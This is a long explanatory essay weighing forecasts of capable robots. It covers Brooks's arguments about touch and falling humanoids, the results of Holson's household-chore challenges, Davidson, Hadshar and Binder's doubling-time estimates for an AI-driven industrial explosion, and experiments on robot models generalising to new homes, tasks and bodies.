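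Brooks also doubts that developers are teaching robots the right thing. A policy only reacts to the latest sensor readings, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Figure's Helix partly addresses this by pairing a slow network with a fast one. Since no laboratory had come close to demonstrating real dexterity, Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

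### What the match experiment supports

The essay cites as evidence two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with her fingertips anesthetized. She fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long to light one.

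She does light it, though. A reader named Oliver, who also researches robot manipulation, pointed out in the comments that she had relied on her fingertips all her life and needed only about 20 seconds to find another way. He expected that with practice she would do about as well without them. His group has built soft robot hands that manipulate objects robustly with no sensors, because the material gives way in useful directions. Oliver still agreed with Brooks that touch would eventually matter.

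Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she could not do what factory workers do all day, such as reaching into a space they can't see, recognizing several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. This is a better example than the match, because a camera on the robot's head doesn't help when the robot is reaching into a bag.

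Brooks told a third reader that current approaches would be unable to learn the tasks at all, and that he was not arguing about speed. The match videos don't support a claim that strong. They show that a person who loses feeling in the fingertips becomes much slower and clumsier. That matters a great deal in a factory, but less to someone who is out while a robot tidies the kitchen.

### Why a falling robot is dangerous

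Brooks also objects to humanoids that walk because they could hurt people nearby when they fall, a danger that would remain even if their hands were perfect. People walk on springy legs, storing energy in their tendons at one step and reusing it at the next. Today's humanoids are stiff, and when one starts to tip over, powerful motors swing its legs to catch it. If the robot recovers, it gets rid of the extra energy by pushing against the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds, but if it falls, its metal legs are still moving fast and may hit someone.

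Small humanoids feel safe to stand beside, but they are a poor guide to large ones. If every length in a robot grows by a factor s, its volume grows by s³, and so does its mass if the materials stay the same. The energy of a moving leg is

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

so at the same speed it also grows by s³. A robot 50% taller has 1.5³, or about 3.4 times, the energy in its legs, and one twice as tall has 2³, or 8 times. Brooks thinks the true figure is higher still. The strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only by s², so a larger robot needs proportionally thicker and heavier legs.

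The energy released in a fall grows even faster with size, because a taller robot also has further to drop. A robot 0.9 meters tall that weighs 10 kilograms, with its center of mass halfway up, releases about 10 × 9.8 × 0.45 = 44 joules when it falls flat. Doubling every length raises its weight to 80 kilograms and its center of mass to 0.9 meters, so the fall releases about 706 joules, 16 times as much.

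Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot. When a reader suggested cutting the motors as soon as a fall begins, Brooks answered that the limbs would already be moving and the robot would still be heavy. Industrial robots must also have a red emergency stop button that cuts the power, but cutting the power to a balancing robot makes it fall over.

Makers have some ways to reduce the danger of a humanoid falling on someone. A commenter who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, said that robots can work in an area closed off from people, and that 24 months was a conservative plan for making one that could safely leave it. Brooks told him not to expect it that soon. Other makers are building lighter humanoids, but a light robot can't carry much or steady an old person getting out of bed, and care of the elderly is one of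 the main reasons people give for wanting humanoids. The easiest solution is to put the robot on a wide, heavy base with wheels, which makes it much less likely to fall on anyone, though wheels don't help on stairs.

### Humanoids that do not look human

Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids by about 2040, fifteen years after his essay. He thinks most will roll on wheels. They may have one, two or three arms, and many will have simple two-fingered grippers or suction cups. Some will have cameras in their hands, or low on the body to view the ground. He predicts that people will still call them humanoids, much as "self-driving car" came to include taxis that get help from remote staff.

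So Brooks is skeptical of today's designs and timelines but rather optimistic about robots. In slides from the same month, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks (2025) called this a golden age for putting robots to work. Smartphones had made cameras and motion sensors cheap, electric scooters had done the same for strong motors and batteries, and a three-dollar chip could outperform the main processor of a robot from fifteen years earlier. He expects specialized hands for fruit, clothing or small mechanical parts to open large markets. His model is the suction gripper, which has become much better at picking goods from a jumbled pile, partly because the cup bends to fit the object and partly because packaging companies changed their plastic to suit the cups.

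In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeats a ten-year forecast he first made in March 2025: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He adds that without new kinds of mechanical systems, walking humanoids will remain too dangerous to stand close to. He allows that dexterity may improve markedly in the meantime and still be pathetic, but he gives no test for "pathetic", which makes the forecast hard to score. A robot that cleared tables and folded laundry in 2034, slowly and with two-fingered grippers, could please its owner and still be consistent with the forecast.

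The scorecard also lists what a person has to overlook to believe the makers' promises. The robots in their videos mostly pinch objects, very slowly. People operate the robots remotely whenever visitors are watching. The batteries last minutes, and a robot that falls needs help to get up. One chief executive had nevertheless said that humanoids would be in 10% of American homes by 2030. Brooks goes too far in saying that the robots had shown no practical work, since Figure says its humanoids had by then been working for a paying customer for a year. But some makers shared his view of the hype. He quotes the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, who told the Wall Street Journal that the company was still trying to make a humanoid that does useful work.

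### His record as a forecaster

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, which he has scored every January since and plans to keep scoring until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, he declared several of them correct ahead of time, including two about robots, because he saw no chance of anyone achieving them before the years he had given. The table lists the predictions most relevant here, with his own account of what had happened.

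| Predicted in 2018 | His date | His account in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Very slow progress on jointed fingers |
| A robot can get around almost any American home | Lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, affordable product no earlier than 2035 | No lab demonstration yet |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
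| A robot carries packages from a van to inside the front door | No earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Driverless taxis in a major American city pick up and drop off anywhere | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offers something that looks like this, with remote human help |

A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if progress is faster than the forecaster expects. That is a fair test for someone who warns against hype, and Brooks has mostly passed it. He says he was a little too optimistic overall. He now thinks his dates for a home robot that can cope with steps and clutter may be too early, because the homes in company videos resemble movie sets with wide, clear paths.

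The taxis are the exception. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one he had expected no earlier than 2032. He doesn't count it as a miss, because in 2018 everyone took "driverless" to mean that the car needed no human help. The companies did promise that, but passengers were getting rides without a driver about eight years before his date. Household robots could easily lead to the same dispute if they do most chores alone and call a remote operator when they get stuck.

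Brooks says he nearly made a mistake in 2018 by predicting when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but he left the prediction out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. He did fail to foresee the success of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which launched 46 times in its first eight years and 582 times in its first sixteen. He puts that growth at 38% a year and calls it very high for any complex technology.

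In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, posted on August 1, Brooks (2026) argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Hype can build within months. A well-engineered product typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption if it is software, and longer if it is hardware. Reshaping the economy has taken more than 50 years of continuous use, even for home electricity and container shipping.

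If robots that learn from touch are still at the research stage, these numbers imply solid demonstrations between the mid-2030s and the mid-2040s, and mass use decades later. This is consistent with his forecast of many humanoids by 2040 only because he expects those robots to use wheels and grippers that already work.

A reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, especially with AI. Brooks accused him of wanting to live at a special time and said there was no reason to think this time was different. That is a poor answer. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came the next month, decades ahead of forecast, so research, at least, can now go much faster than experienced people predict. But the longest of Brooks's four time scales come from building hardware and getting people to adopt it, which a proof doesn't require.

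### The household challenges

The clearest evidence against the touch argument comes from a test that Brooks praised. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with him at Robust.AI, thought robots were good at folding laundry because the task tolerates their limits. Operators could not feel what the robot touched, could do little with its fingers except open and close them, and could place things only to within one to three centimeters. Brooks quotes Holson's list of limits in full to support his own case.

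Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025) therefore set 15 chores meant to require something better, with a bronze, silver and gold medal in each of five events. They included spreading peanut butter, turning a sock inside out, using a dog-waste bag, washing a greasy pan and opening a lock with a key. A robot had to work by itself in a single unedited video, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson took in his own demonstration. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest chores, and three to ten years before one could hang up a dress shirt with at least one button done.

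Robots completed most of the chores within three months. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned its latest model on each chore separately, using under nine hours of examples for most of them. The robots had two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. They won gold in three events and silver in the other two. In a comment reproduced in the newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson listed his assumptions about force feedback, many-fingered hands and getting wet, and concluded that "I was wrong on all those counts."

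He explained how cameras could be enough in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence puts a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, where it records how soft things squash. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the images show the knife bending and the bread sinking, and the policy can learn from them how hard the robot is pressing. Soft material works roughly like a spring, so if a rubber fingertip gives by one millimeter per newton of force, an image of it squashed by three millimeters is about as good as a reading of three newtons.

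Teleoperation also helps explain the result. The robots learned from operators who could feel little or nothing through the machine, so the operators could demonstrate only chores that a person can do largely by sight. Those chores include more housework than either Holson or Brooks had thought. But this kind of training is limited to them, because a robot can't imitate a job that its operators can't demonstrate.

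### How much the robots achieved

Scientific American says Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 challenges, but the number is probably 10 under the rules, because the robot needed a tool to peel an orange and Physical Intelligence did not count that as a success. The robot was also given leeway on the key challenge. Holson had wanted a bunch of keys dropped into the robot's palm and sorted out there, but the robot picked its key up from a table and turned it around with both grippers. Holson still lists the one-handed version as unclaimed in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, a second and harder set of challenges. That version tests the finger skill that Brooks says robots lack.

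On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Physical Intelligence says it did not try to maximize these figures. If its reinforcement learning method halved failures here too, as it roughly did for espresso, the average success rate would rise to about 76%. That would still be far too low for someone who wants a robot to clean the pans every day.

The time limit was generous as well. A robot that took ten times as long as a person and worked around the clock would do 2.4 hours of human work a day, even if it never failed. Robots are getting faster, though. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era beat Physical Intelligence's time with the key by 25% and its time with the sock by 30%. Its robot also peeled an orange without a tool.

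The robots needed both the few examples of each chore and the broad training that came before them. When Physical Intelligence gave the same examples to a model that had never trained on robot data, it completed none of the chores and made 9% of the possible progress. Holson warns that even the successful policies might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. The challenges never tested whether a robot could do a new chore in a new house, so Brooks's doubts about that remain.

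### Touch after the challenges

The results refute the broad claim that robots trained on camera images can't learn delicate, forceful work. Brooks had made this claim, and gave cleaning peanut butter off a robot's own hand as an example of what humanoids would have to do. A robot with no sense of touch did that task three months later.

They weaken his claim about human-level dexterity much less. A camera can't measure force when nothing visible bends, or when the hand is in the way. The founder of Touchlab, a Scottish company that works on robot touch, points out in Smith's *Handle with care* that a robot's hand blocks the camera's view at the moment it grasps something. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the geometry supports his point. Rich Walker, whose company Shadow Robot makes artificial hands, says in the same article that there is still no engineering science of touch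 that designers could use to work out which sensors a given job needs.

Some developers are adding touch anyway. Figure, which Brooks had criticized for relying on video, uses touch sensors and palm cameras with Helix 02. Chip.pl's *Dotykowe sny. Przełomowa sztuczna inteligencja uczy roboty humanoidalne ludzkiej zręczności* (2026) describes a humanoid system from Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch that learns to predict how touch and force will change as it handles an object. The system predicts a compressed summary of the sensor readings that keeps meaningful patterns of contact and drops noise. If this approach works widely, robots could learn a good way to represent touch from data, and engineers would not have to spend decades inventing one as they did for sound.

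Fast, forceful work is still difficult for robots. Hammering a nail is one of Holson's new challenges, along with catching an egg, opening a granola bar and putting on a duvet cover. At a robot sports event in August 2026, humanoids broke sprinting records but struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026).

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but after the challenges he cut his estimate to at least six years, or 2032 at the earliest. He expects most of that time to be spent on reliability and safety, and would prefer a robot with arms on a wheeled base. In 2018, Brooks predicted that dexterous hands would arrive between 2030 and 2040. The two colleagues now disagree about how much a robot can do without a sense of touch, but a slow, wheeled home robot with simple grippers in the mid-2030s would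 fit both forecasts.

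## The view that robots will follow quickly once AI can do most thinking work

A third group expects capable robots within a few years of AI that can do most thinking work, whenever that AI arrives. Brooks and Holson judge the future of robotics partly by how long it has taken so far, with people doing the research. The third group thinks that pace will stop being a useful guide once AI can do the work of engineers. This view doesn't depend on today's robots being good or on their makers keeping their promises.

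In this view, when capable robots arrive depends on when AI can do most thinking work. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues for the view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He writes that current systems are not close to doing everything a skilled employee can do at a computer, and that nobody knows whether AI that can will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Someone who accepts his whole argument could therefore still expect no capable robots until 2055.

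### Why AI engineers would change the pace

A company that wants a better robot hand needs people to design it, write its control software, choose which training examples to record and plan a factory to make it. If AI could do all of that, the company could assign the equivalent of thousands of engineers to each job. It would still have to wait for parts and tests, but a shortage of skilled people would no longer slow it down.

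Binder goes further and argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, so the AI would already be good at spatial reasoning and at predicting how objects move. Like Hausman, he thinks remote-controlled machines show that the hardware is good enough. Operators have used such machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. He adds that amputees farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers on a cable. But many of them also have a second hand that can feel, so the hook is weaker evidence than it seems. His better point is that robots don't need to use human tools. Engineers can bolt a drill onto an arm, which is much easier than building a hand that can hold the drill and pull its trigger.

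### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought gave this view its standard form in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect physical work to change in three stages, all after AI has begun to speed up its own development.

The first stage is AI-directed human labor, in which one AI system might coordinate hundreds of people on a building site. This could start early because it needs no robots. Davidson and Hadshar guess that it could raise physical output about tenfold.

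Robots then take over the physical work as they improve, until factories can run and expand without people. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories that can build another like it, with machines making parts for other machines. They don't expect any single robot to copy itself. Many of the robots would be humanoids at first, because existing equipment is built for people, but other shapes would probably replace them.

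The last stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build larger things. The reasoning is that smaller things reproduce faster, as bacteria reproduce faster than animals. This is by far the most speculative stage, and the estimates of early growth do not depend on it.

All three stages would move more slowly than progress in AI software, because companies can't copy robots the way they copy programs. Davidson and Hadshar also stress that people could choose to stop at any stage.

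### Two estimates of the first doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first uses American manufacturers, which in 2022 owned about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and added about $2.6 trillion of value. (The note prints both figures as billions, which does not change the ratio.) If all of that value went into new factories and machines, it would match the existing stock in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, but building complex factories takes time, which would lengthen it. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

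The other estimate starts from wages. A robot that works day and night, at twice the pace of an average worker, does the work of six people. If each person earns $40,000 a year, that work is worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 pays for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar calculation to argue that doubling times measured in months are possible.

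The payback time is too short to use as a doubling time. Today's price for a robot includes only a small part of the cost of its factory, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double in one year, the builders would need to pay for a new factory out of a single year's production, so that part of the price would rise tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is also part of the price.

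The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The one-year figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

### Binder's calculation

Binder reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which show what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Binder uses the 2017 tables to work out how fast these industries could grow if robots did all the work and the industries used everything they made to expand.

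The calculation is easiest to follow for a single industry that makes everything it needs:

growth rate = (share reinvested × output ÷ capital) − depreciation rate

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

Capital is the value of the buildings and machines. Output is what they produce in a year, minus the materials they use. The depreciation rate is the share of the capital that wears out each year. The number 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

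Manufacturing can serve as an example. Davidson and Hadshar put its capital at $5.4 trillion and its output at $2.6 trillion. In Binder's data, equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value each year and buildings lose 2% to 4%. A reasonable rate for a mixture of the two is 9%, so manufacturing capital would lose about $0.49 trillion in value a year.

| Case | Output a year | Reinvested | Left after replacing worn-out capital | Growth rate | Doubling time |
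|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth reinvested, roughly as today | $2.6tn | $0.52tn | $0.03tn | 0.6% | 110 years |
| Everything reinvested | $2.6tn | $2.6tn | $2.11tn | 39% | 1.8 years |
| Everything reinvested, plants run longer and make 50% more | $3.9tn | $3.9tn | $3.41tn | 63% | 1.1 years |
| Half reinvested, plants run longer and make 50% more | $3.9tn | $1.95tn | $1.46tn | 27% | 2.6 years |

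The top row shows why growth is slow now. Binder writes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Companies have little reason to build far more factories because they couldn't find the workers to run them. Full automation would remove that limit, since factories could build the robots that run them. Owners would gain by reinvesting much more, and the factories could run all night.

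Manufacturers can't really make everything they need, because they also depend on mines, power stations and roads. In the first part of his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder includes these and solves the same problem for all the industries together:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of every industry's output. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials it uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital it needs. The growth rate g is the largest at which all industries can expand together without running short of anything. The table shows how the doubling time, in years, changes as Binder adds more realistic assumptions.

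| Assumptions, each added to those above | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New equipment waits 1 month and buildings 6 months before use | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

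By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. The economy takes far longer to double because robots are a small part of what it has to build. At the fastest growth rate, robot manufacturing would make up 1.4% of output, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery, up from 1.1% for machinery today.

Binder says in his essay that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but the effect looks larger in his own series. With robot bodies ten times as expensive and ten times as much computing for each worker replaced, the doubling time for plants running day and night rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

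These figures are also for an economy that has already reorganized around heavy industry. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change from today's economy, using the output of electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. With realistic construction delays and saving, that output first doubles in four to five years, then doubles again in roughly half that time. Starting this growth would not require a national effort. In a simpler model, investors who put 0.1% of GDP a year into automated industry would double total output in about twelve years, compared with about five years at 13%.

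### From 5 million robots to 3 billion

Small differences in doubling time have large effects over a few decades. Suppose the world starts with 5 million robots, roughly the number of industrial robots now in factories, and needs 3 billion, or more than one for every three people. That is a 600-fold increase, or 9.2 doublings, because 2 multiplied by itself 9.2 times is about 600. At one doubling a year it takes about 9 years. At 9% a year it takes

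ln(600) ÷ ln(1.09) = 6.40 ÷ 0.086 = 74 years

so a person who is 40 today would probably see the 3 billion robots in one case and probably not in the other. Davidson and Hadshar report that the number of robots in the world last doubled in six years, a pace at which the same growth would take 55 years.

This example uses today's industrial arms as a stand-in for general robots, but most of those arms could not staff a new factory. When Davidson and Hadshar wrote, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots of any kind. Growing from 100,000 to 3 billion would take almost 15 doublings.

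Some skeptics are closer to Davidson and Hadshar than they seem, because the number of robots starts so low. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects that once a working prototype has all the abilities of a person, it will take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion affordable robots, because companies need time to build factories and get approval from regulators. If the number of robots starts at 100,000 and doubles every year, it also takes 10 years to reach 100 million and about 13 to reach a billion.

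Growth might speed up from one doubling a year. Products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the growth rate of robots would double after every one to five doublings in their number. If it took three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. The world would then get from 5 million robots to 3 billion in a little over five years. If this pattern continued, there would be infinitely many robots within six years, so it must end at some point.

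Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set the final limit on the number of robots. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots, if they were as efficient as human bodies. Since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, they think robots might eventually do so in days or weeks. They admit that this comparison leaves out the factories and machines that robots depend on, any of which could improve more slowly and slow the growth in robot numbers.

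In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that better use of existing methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Automated industry would not need offices, payroll departments or trucks with cabs. It could also return to older methods that used many workers and few machines, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, because labor would be cheap and machines scarce.

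### Mines, energy and construction

As the economy grows, miners have to dig up poorer ore, but Binder finds that this lowers the growth rate only from about 79% a year to 77%. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would mean mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that by the time the economy was ten times its present size, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% now, and each ton of copper would need more than three times as much capital. The effect on growth is small because mining is a small part of the economy and aluminum can replace copper in most electrical equipment.

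Oil is a harder limit. Enough remains to build a second economy the size of today's, but not one five times as large. An economy that switched entirely to nuclear power would double in about 1.4 years, and one that used solar panels with four hours of battery storage would take about 1.5. In his reply to comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is too optimistic for today's technology. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* instead proposes a very light solar system designed to last only a year, which could generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days. It depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

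Slow construction has less effect than one might expect, because builders can start early. If the economy doubles every year and a mine takes three years to open, companies can begin work on eight times today's mining capacity now. The cost is that unfinished mines tie up steel and machines without producing anything. Binder gives a simple formula for this:

growth rate = a × e^(−growth rate × L)

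where a is the growth rate without delays and L is the average wait in years. With a at 0.8, the economy doubles in about 10 months when there is no wait. A two-year wait for everything stretches that to about 22 months, which is a serious delay but still far faster than any economy has grown.

### Permits, suppliers and customers

Planning ahead doesn't help builders if a government refuses permission. Binder's faster estimates assume that permits take no time, and in his essay he relies on competition to make governments grant them. If one American state bans the robots, he argues, its neighbor will get the factories, and if one country bans them, a rival will get the military advantage. This argument explains why some government would allow an industrial explosion, but not why the explosion would be fast. Binder's calculation is for an economy with about 400 industries that imports nothing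 extra, whereas a small country with permissive laws would have to buy chips and machine tools from countries that might refuse to sell them.

Chips might be a problem even with every government's help. A reader of the series thought that advanced chip production would probably be the main bottleneck because of its long lead times and complex suppliers. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital needed, so companies could make up for the delays by investing more in chip plants. He had not studied the question in detail, though, and he later wrote that robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than energy does. His method is weakest here because it measures machines in dollars, and even a cheap machine can hold up a whole industry if only one company knows how to make it.

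Another reader asked who would buy all these goods if the economy doubled every month. Binder's essay offers a good answer for the early years. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only 3.3 doublings, so demand for ordinary goods might not sustain the growth for long. After that, he and others mostly cite rivalry between companies and countries, including arms races, as the source of demand. Demand for robots could also be weak at the start. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd notes that clumsy robots would sell less well, that some jobs would require robots to be safer than people, and that a public backlash could keep them out of others.

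Some economists object to the mathematics. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that earlier models, including one of Davidson's, produce explosive growth only by assuming that extra capital never becomes less productive. Even slightly diminishing returns would eventually bring growth back to normal. Binder's calculation depends on the same assumption, but the return to normal can take a long time. Suppose each 1% of extra capital added only 0.9% to output. After a 600-fold expansion, a factory would still produce about 53% as much per dollar of capital as it did at first, so growth would be much slower than at the start but still very fast.

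### Experiments that cannot be hurried

Concrete takes time to harden, however intelligent the builder is, and a new chip plant needs months of adjustment before most of its chips work. Binder includes such delays in his estimates, but he doesn't include time for research because his calculation uses only existing production methods.

That reply works for steel mills but not for robots, because someone has to develop robots that can do nearly all factory, mining and construction work before the doublings can begin. AI engineers could try thousands of designs in simulation and test many at once, but they would still need to find out whether a hand lasts through a year of real use. Davidson and Hadshar expect more robots to provide more data and allow more experiments, but this would help mainly after the first few million exist. The wait between AI that can do most thinking work and the first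 good general robot is therefore the least certain part of the forecast, and neither growth calculation covers it.

### The assumption that matters most

Binder's results change by a factor of two or three when he varies working hours, energy sources, delays or saving. They change far more if robots can't do all the work, because reinvesting nearly everything makes sense only when robots can staff the new factories. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that output depends on "weak links", the essential tasks that are hardest to automate.

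Binder replies that people freed from every other task could do the ones that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This would take a little over four years at one doubling a year, and he expects robots to learn the remaining tasks in that time. But if robots could do only half the work, production could only double. His argument also depends on people such as former accountants being able to learn whatever the robots can't do, which may be highly skilled work.

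For factories to multiply quickly, robots would need to do something like 95% of the work in construction, mining, metals, machinery and power, at a reasonable cost. They would not need to do jobs such as babysitting and medicine, which Binder points out have no bearing on how fast factories can multiply. Binder supports the claim that robots could do the necessary work with a few paragraphs about remote-controlled machines and simple grippers, whereas his growth calculation runs to four long articles. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, complained of much the same thing, that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

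Brooks's doubts about touch apply to that assumption. They matter less for assembly lines, which engineers can redesign around simple grippers. Repairs are harder to redesign because a mechanic often has to work by feel inside a jammed machine.

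## Do robots handle new places and tasks better as training data grows?

The developers expect robots to cope with unfamiliar homes and jobs once they have enough varied training data. Since 2025, several teams have tested this with homes, jobs or robot bodies that were not in the training data. Adding data has clearly helped, but much more with some of these changes than with others.

### Four kinds of novelty

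A robot that has learned to clear one table in one kitchen can face four kinds of change. It may encounter new objects, such as a mug with an odd handle, or a new place, such as a kitchen with a higher counter and worse light. Its owner may give it a new task that nobody has shown it how to do, such as loading a dishwasher. Or its maker may put the same model into a new body with longer arms, so that the old movements no longer reach the same spot.

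A new mug usually requires a small change to a movement the robot has already learned, while a new task may require a sequence of movements that isn't in the training data. Physical Intelligence points out that most commercial robots avoid unfamiliar situations by staying in factories and warehouses. A home robot can't avoid new objects and places, but it might face few new tasks if its maker has trained it on the common chores.

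### Unseen homes in 2025

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model gave the first strong evidence about how well robots handle new places. In *π0.5* (2025), Black, Brown and colleagues had only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in real homes. They trained the model mostly on other data, which made up 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training. This included recordings from robots fixed to tables, captioned images from the web, and people talking a robot through a job step by step. The robot could then spend 10 to 15 minutes cleaning a kitchen or bedroom in a home it had never entered, following one general instruction.

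The places and objects were new, but the model had trained on those chores, and its results were inconsistent. Physical Intelligence later tested π0.5 on two short jobs in an unseen home, after training it on robot recordings of the same jobs in other homes. It tidied a spice rack in 32% of attempts and the top of a dresser in 25%.

### When video of people helps

Those two scores come from *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, in which Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested whether video of people could fill the gaps in robot data. People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists repeated each of four jobs for three to five hours. Software estimated their hand movements from the video, and the team treated the hands as one more kind of robot. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts of this video and robot recordings of the most similar job.

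| Job | What was missing from the robot data | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The place | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The place | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | The objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by color | The task | 57% | 78% |

The scores for the spice rack and dresser are success rates. The other two scores measure the share of objects or eggs that ended up in the right place. Placing eggs at random in the two cartons would get about half of them right, so a robot that scored 57% was barely sorting them. The robot could already put an egg in a carton, and it learned the sorting rule from the video.

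For the spice rack and the dresser, people had already recorded video in the home where the test took place, so these results are not zero-shot. A company that relied on this method would have to send someone with a camera to every customer, which is cheaper than sending a robot and an operator but still inconvenient.

More importantly, human video helped only when the robot data was varied enough. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of the model pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety in their robot data, counted as combinations of place and task. At 0% and 25%, adding human video did not help. On the dresser, it did not help even at 50% and may have done harm. At 75% and above the gains were clear, and they grew when the team added recordings from other kinds of robot. With little pretraining, the model's internal representations of human hands and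 robot grippers formed separate clusters, which merged with more pretraining.

*UniWAM* (2026) reports a similar threshold for a different kind of model. The paper compares training on between 250 and 5,000 hours of robot data with and without an equal amount of first-person human video, testing the robot in unfamiliar conditions. Human video made the robot worse at the smaller amounts, but it helped from 1,000 hours, and the benefit kept growing as the data increased. Because two teams found this pattern, it is less likely to be a quirk of one model. The pattern also means that a disappointing result from a small experiment is weak evidence of what a large company could do with the same kind of video.

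### A new body and a new appliance

New bodies and new tasks are harder to study, and the best evidence comes from Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026). The company had collected shirt-folding data on a small two-armed robot. It then had the model fold shirts with two UR5e arms, which are much larger and heavier industrial machines with imprecise grippers. Nobody had recorded laundry folding on the UR5e robot, and the model had to use a noticeably different strategy, but it folded shirts consistently.

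Physical Intelligence also asked the people who had recorded the original folding data to try the UR5e arms for the first time. These operators had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience, and the model matched their success rate. The comparison is useful because it shows how much of the difficulty comes from the machine, but it is a fairly easy standard to meet, since the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

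To test a new task, the team told the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several of these coaching sessions, the team used the coach's instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot could then do the job without a coach. Nobody had to demonstrate the task by teleoperation.

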